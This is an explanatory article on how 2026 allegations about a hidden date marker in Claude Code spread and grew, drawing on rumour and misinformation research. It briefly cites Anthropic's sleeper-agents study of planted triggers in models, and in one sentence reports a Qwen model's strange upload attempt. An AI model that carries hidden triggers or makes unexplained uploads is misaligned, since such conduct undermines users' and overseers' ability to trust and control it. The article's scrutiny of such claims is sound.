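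State laws on advanced AI add little protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of ten bills in seven states makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. Disclose.io's concern is that developers who must reduce the risk of cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse requests that merely look like hacking, such as a request to analyse a suspicious program. It recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which requires the access to be unauthorised. An authorised test therefore isn't a cyberattack under that definition, although a developer's model may still refuse to help with the test.

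## Why unverified allegations spread

A tester can document a finding carefully but can't control how other people retell it. In the summer of 2026, the discovery of the hidden date marker in Claude Code went from a Reddit post to a national security warning in eight days. The central finding was true, but several people who passed it on made bigger claims without adding any evidence.

### From a Reddit post to a national warning

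The Reddit user LegitMichel777 found the marker by accident, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC. Claude Code was disabling a feature called Remote Control whenever a proxy was on, and LegitMichel777 took the program apart and found the hidden function. LegitMichel777's post of 30 June called it spyware and claimed that the program covertly transmits "whether you are in China", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic labels Claude Code 'high-risk software', bars employees from using it*. This went beyond the evidence, since the function read a time-zone setting and a server's name. Thereallo published the code on the same day and made a narrower claim, that the function probably stayed inactive for most users.

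AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the function in a post on X on Tuesday, 30 June. This was important new evidence. Over the next week, a few people repeated the code analysis, but most articles only retold what was already public.

The retellings changed the claim. The Decoder called the function a "covert surveillance feature" and wrote that Anthropic could read the marker instantly, although nobody had recorded a marker arriving at Anthropic. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns*, reported claims that Claude identified requests from China "or treated them differently", though no one had shown any difference in treatment. Tarre also placed the fingerprints in instructions "inside the model", but the code was in the program on the user's computer.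 The security vendors Tarre quoted commented on the reports without testing anything. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, described the tracking as "spyware-like" but kept Thereallo's view that the code wasn't malicious.

Other retellings were wrong. Punto Informatico's *Alibaba vieta ai dipendenti di usare Claude Code* confused the marker with the Remote Control feature and named 2.1.196 as the version that removed it. A reader who trusted this would have kept the last version that contained the marker. Mint reported in its headline that Anthropic had banned its own tool. The marker also got an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software wrote the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), and the page carries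 a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. One of the reasons it gives for counting the case as an incident is unrelated to the marker and describes a boss who uses AI projections to make decisions at work.

On 2 July the Chinese technology company Alibaba told its staff that it would ban Claude Code in the office from 10 July. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quotes the internal notice, in which Alibaba said the tool "was recently discovered to carry back-door risks" and mentioned a "comprehensive evaluation". Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. According to Techzine's *A world turned upside down*, the financial publisher Yicai reported the ban first, Reuters relied on a single source, and Alibaba confirmed nothing publicly. Without the evaluation itself, outsiders had nothing new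 to check.

The wording became stronger again when others reported the ban. Techzine's article turned Alibaba's "back-door risks" into a claim that Anthropic "has built a backdoor". *China Warns Users of 'Security Backdoor Vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) credits Alibaba's engineers with uncovering the time-zone checks, although LegitMichel777 and Thereallo had already published them.

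China's National Vulnerability Database issued its warning on 8 July. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* paraphrases it as saying that the database had "detected a security backdoor vulnerability", which makes the developers' finding sound like the database's own. CBS News reported that the allegations had first emerged in the specialist press a week earlier. The next day, Chow wrote that Anthropic had confirmed embedding hidden code "to track user locations". That overstates the admission in Shihipar's published words, which mention resellers and distillation but not locations.

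Reuters and Global Times both mentioned Alibaba's ban in their reports on the warning. A reader could easily count a programmer, a large company and a government agency as three sources, although the public evidence for all three was the same passage of code. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) pointed out that the ban was not independent confirmation of the allegations, and that no public audit had shown remote control or the theft of source code.

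One Chinese security company, Antiy, did add evidence from its own analysis of the program. Its report, *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, last updated on the day of the warning, rates the evidence for the hidden checks as moderate to high, treats the use of the marker on Anthropic's servers as an inference, and finds insufficient evidence of spyware or code theft. Antiy still prefers the term "backdoor risk", as the Chinese authorities do. It also dates the Reddit post to March, probably because Shihipar said the experiment began then.

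### What makes people pass on a rumour

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied rumours in the United States during the Second World War. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) they proposed a formula:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the formula multiplies i and a, there should be no rumour if either is zero. If everyone could read exactly what Quill sends to its maker, people might be angry, but they would have little to speculate about.

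Allport and Postman had no units for importance or ambiguity and did not test the formula by experiment. Their experiments measured distortion. One person described a picture to a second who hadn't seen it, the second described it to a third, and so on. About 70 per cent of the details disappeared over five or six retellings. One picture showed a white man on a train holding a razor while he talked to a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with it, someone in the chain said the Black man held the razor, which fitted a common prejudice of the time. People online can copy a post word for word, so this kind of loss is more likely when they summarise it, translate it or write a headline about it.

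Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick came closer to testing the formula in *A Field Experiment on Rumor Transmission and Distortion* (1955). They had a school principal take girls out of class without explanation, and planted a rumour among a few other pupils about missing examination papers. The rumour spread widely, and pupils speculated more where the event mattered more to them. The role of importance was less clear in later studies, which Ralph Rosnow reviewed in *Inside Rumor* (1991). He proposed four influences: general uncertainty, personal anxiety, belief in the rumour, and whether its outcome affects the person who hears it. On this view, a programmer who has just given Claude Code access to an employer's code has more reason to repeat the story than someone who has only read about the tool.

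Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia treat rumour as a way for a group to work out together what is happening. Under their definition in *Rumor Psychology* (2007), a rumour must be unverified but need not be false. For *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet* (2004), they classified the statements in 14 online discussions of rumours. The largest category, about 29 per cent, was attempts to make sense of the situation. The study was observational and its sample small, but it suggests that many people who discuss a rumour are looking for an explanation rather than simply believing it. People who took Claude Code apart after reading the Reddit post were also looking for an explanation, and had better tools for finding one.

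A rumour can affect what people do even if they doubt it. *Rumor and Prediction* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants traded shares in a simulated market and received either news or rumours about the company. They rated the rumours as less credible than the news, but the rumours influenced their trading in much the same way. A company may likewise restrict a coding tool because of a story its managers don't quite believe.

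### Does false news travel faster?

The best-known figures come from *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. The paper covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades (an original tweet and all its retweets) from 2006 to 2017, involving about three million people. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories, and they agreed with one another at least 95 per cent of the time.

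False stories were 70 per cent more likely than true ones to be retweeted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so popular accounts didn't explain the difference. Automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate. The false stories were also more novel than the true ones, which may be one reason people shared them.

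*Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021), by Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander, reanalysed the data from the original study, which had also found that false stories spread in deeper chains from one user to the next. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, these differences in shape almost disappeared. False stories still reached more people, but this seemed to be because they were more contagious, not because they spread by a different mechanism.

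Both papers describe what happened on one platform, and neither is an experiment. The stories were ones fact-checkers had chosen to examine, which leaves out most of the dull truths and falsehoods on Twitter. Vosoughi and colleagues checked a second sample that fact-checkers hadn't selected and got similar results. But readers can't use the 70 per cent figure to judge how likely a particular allegation is to be false. The Claude Code story combined a true finding with unsupported additions, so it would belong in the Twitter data's third category, "mixed", rather than in either of the two main groups.

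### Repetition and correction

Hearing a statement again makes people more likely to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). Students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements on a scale from 1 to 7, on three occasions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. Ratings of the new statements did not rise in this way.

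One person repeating a claim can make it seem more widely held. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues showed in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (2007) that when one member of a group repeated an opinion three times, people judged it to be almost as widespread as when three members each expressed it once. Counting ten reposts as ten sources is a similar mistake. The effect is modest, though, and opening the link in each article is a good defence against it, because it shows when they all lead to the same Reddit post.

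Experiments suggest that corrections work better than people often suppose. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021). The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims alone had raised them by less than 0.07. Many of the effects were still measurable two weeks later. In an earlier series of experiments with more than 10,000 people, Wood and Porter found no reliable sign that corrections strengthen false beliefs.

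People often continue to rely on a claim after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard had caused the fire, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint to explain the thick smoke. They did this less when the correction included another cause, such as arson. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 such studies in 2020 and found that misinformation still had a small effect, on average, after it was corrected.

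"Claude Code isn't spyware" is therefore probably a weaker correction than "Claude Code changed the punctuation of the date to identify resellers", because the second also explains why someone found hidden code. In an experiment, researchers show participants the correction, but someone who read about the marker on 3 July may never have seen a later article. None of the studies described here tested backdoor claims about AI products, so applying them to the Claude Code story is an inference.

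### Why AI products attract these stories

Closed AI systems keep the ambiguity in Allport and Postman's formula high. Only Anthropic knew what its servers did with the marker. Readers had a few sentences from an engineer on X and had to guess the rest. A quick, detailed account from the company would have left them less to guess, although outsiders couldn't have confirmed most of it.

Few readers can judge minified code, even when it is open to inspection, so most rely on the author's reputation, how many others repeat the claim, or how well it fits what they already believe. Antiy's report illustrates the last. In it, Antiy warns that Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers planted triggers in test models, proves nothing about Claude, but also claims that Anthropic reused the experiment's trigger logic in Claude Code. Both involve a date, but nobody has shown that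 the experiment led to the marker in Claude Code or that the marker changed what the model did.

Earlier episodes made a new accusation against Anthropic easier to believe. On 31 March 2026 the company accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code included a function that appeared to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration. In April the security researcher Alexander Hanff accused Anthropic's Claude Desktop of installing spyware on Macs. The program had written files into browsers' folders that would let an extension start a program outside the browser. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) found users who confirmed that the files were there, but no official rebuttal. Antiy later reproduced the behaviour and concluded that nobody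 had proved that data was stolen. Fable 5's hidden restriction followed in June.

These cases make another undisclosed function more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that the company steals code, because none of them showed it doing so. A reader who believes that Anthropic has hidden functions before still needs separate evidence to conclude that it is spying for the US government.

### Who benefits from the accusation?

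Alibaba had at least three reasons to ban Claude Code besides the marker. It sells a competing tool, Qoder, and told its staff to use that instead. It may also have wanted to depend less on American suppliers. Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a wider trend among Chinese technology companies. Finally, Alibaba was not supposed to use Claude at all. Belanger cites a source who told Reuters that a large company risks legal trouble if caught breaking Anthropic's terms, while an individual can usually get around the restrictions safely.

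Anthropic had its own reasons to describe the marker as self-defence. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Techzine reports that the alleged copying involved more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic also wants the US to treat such copying as theft of intellectual property, according to Belanger. Describing the marker as protection against Chinese copyists supports that campaign better than describing it as code hidden from customers.

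China's government competes with the US over AI, and its industry ministry runs the database that issued the warning. The ministry also controls much of what Chinese researchers may publish about flaws. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes rules from 2021 that require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the ministry within 48 hours. The rules forbid publishing code that shows how to exploit a flaw, so outsiders may have less code to run when they try to check a Chinese warning. The rules also forbid exaggerating a flaw's severity. That standard should also apply to the warning itself, which called a three-bit marker a severe threat.

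Security companies and the press have smaller interests of the same kind. Malwarebytes ended its article about the marker with an advertisement for its VPN, and a headline with "spyware" probably attracts more readers than one with "undocumented date formatting". Cohere, which reported the strange upload attempt by a Qwen model, competes with Qwen for customers.

A source's interest in an allegation doesn't prove it false. Antiy openly writes from the perspective of China's national security interests, but its analysis of the code agrees with that of developers without that loyalty. An interest is a reason to look for selective or exaggerated evidence. It matters most when readers have to rely on the source's word, and very little when anyone can repeat the test. People sometimes publish findings that hurt their own side. Belanger relays a Washington Post report that researchers at Peking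 University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found substantial evidence of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested. That makes Anthropic's general complaint more credible, though it doesn't confirm the number of accounts in its letter.

### False alarms and false dismissals

An accusation can do damage before anyone has checked it. Supermicro's shares lost about 40 per cent of their value on the day Bloomberg published its first story about spy chips. If the story was wrong, investors lost that money because of a false report. Anthropic's accusation of copying also lowered Alibaba's share price, according to Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations*, although outsiders couldn't inspect the accounts behind the accusation.

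A false alarm can also harm people whom nobody accused. If buyers conclude from a single case that "Chinese models call home", a small Chinese company that has never collected anyone's data loses customers too. American companies lose customers in the same way when Chinese buyers generalise from Claude Code. Users may not be any safer, because someone who replaces a tool over a backdoor rumour usually chooses another that nobody has inspected. The news reports of Alibaba's ban, for example, give no sign that anyone had examined Qoder for hidden functions.

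Dismissing a true warning can be worse. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers in an official US standard, could contain a backdoor. Whoever had chosen certain constants in it might hold a secret key that made the output predictable. They said they weren't accusing anyone. Specialists could follow the argument, but the method stayed in the standard and some companies used it in their products. NIST advised against it only in September 2013, six years later, after newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it.

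Exaggeration makes readers more likely to dismiss the accurate parts of an allegation. The Reddit post about Claude Code was right about the hidden function, but its label, "spyware", was easy for critics to attack. A reader who learns that the program stole no files may conclude that the whole story was a rumour. eWeek reports that Anthropic disputed the word "backdoor". It had a good argument, but that argument didn't answer the complaint that it had hidden a function from its users.

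General warnings about misinformation can have a similar effect. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested several common ways of fighting misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and reported in *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024) that these methods made people doubt true statements as well as false ones. Accused people can exploit such doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians could regain some support by calling a true report of a scandal misinformation. This worked when participants read about the scandal, but generally not when they saw it on video. A recording of network traffic may be similarly hard to dismiss.

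False allegations also make it more reasonable to dismiss true ones. Suppose one in ten prominent backdoor allegations is true, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the number of false ones triples, the odds fall to 1 to 27, and someone with a real finding needs evidence with a likelihood ratio three times as high to be equally convincing. A company that wanted to hide a backdoor could therefore benefit from many careless accusations against it, if each was easy to disprove.
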